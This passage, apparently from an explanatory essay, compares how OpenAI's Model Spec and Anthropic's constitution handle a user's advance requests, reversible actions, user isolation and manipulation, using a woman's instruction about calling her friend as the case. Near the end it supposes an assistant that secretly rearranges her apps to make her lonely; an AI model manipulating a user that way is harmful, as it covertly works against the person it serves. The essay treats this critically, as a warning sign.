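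The Spec also covers advance requests. In its example, a user asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask once whether they want to make an exception, and place the order if they do. If the user orders cupcakes for their child's class, it should place the order without asking. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to set themselves stricter rules that are at least hard to undo later. Under OpenAI's rule, the model would drop the woman's January instruction to ring her friend if she knowingly cancelled it in March.

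OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record two earlier revisions that are also relevant to her case. In September 2025 the company told its models to prefer reversible actions, and in October 2025 it added a section discouraging behaviour that could contribute to a user's isolation. An assistant that held every call and never mentioned the friend again might go against the October section, even though the woman had asked for quiet.

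These documents state the companies' aims. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version. Anthropic says much the same about Claude and the constitution.

Under either document, the assistant could tell the woman what it has noticed about her evenings, but it should not ring her friend against her instructions. Influence is harder to regulate. Anthropic treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. This would apply to an assistant that secretly rearranged her apps to make her lonely, but not to one that openly suggested a call every evening for a year, even though those suggestions might also change what she wants.
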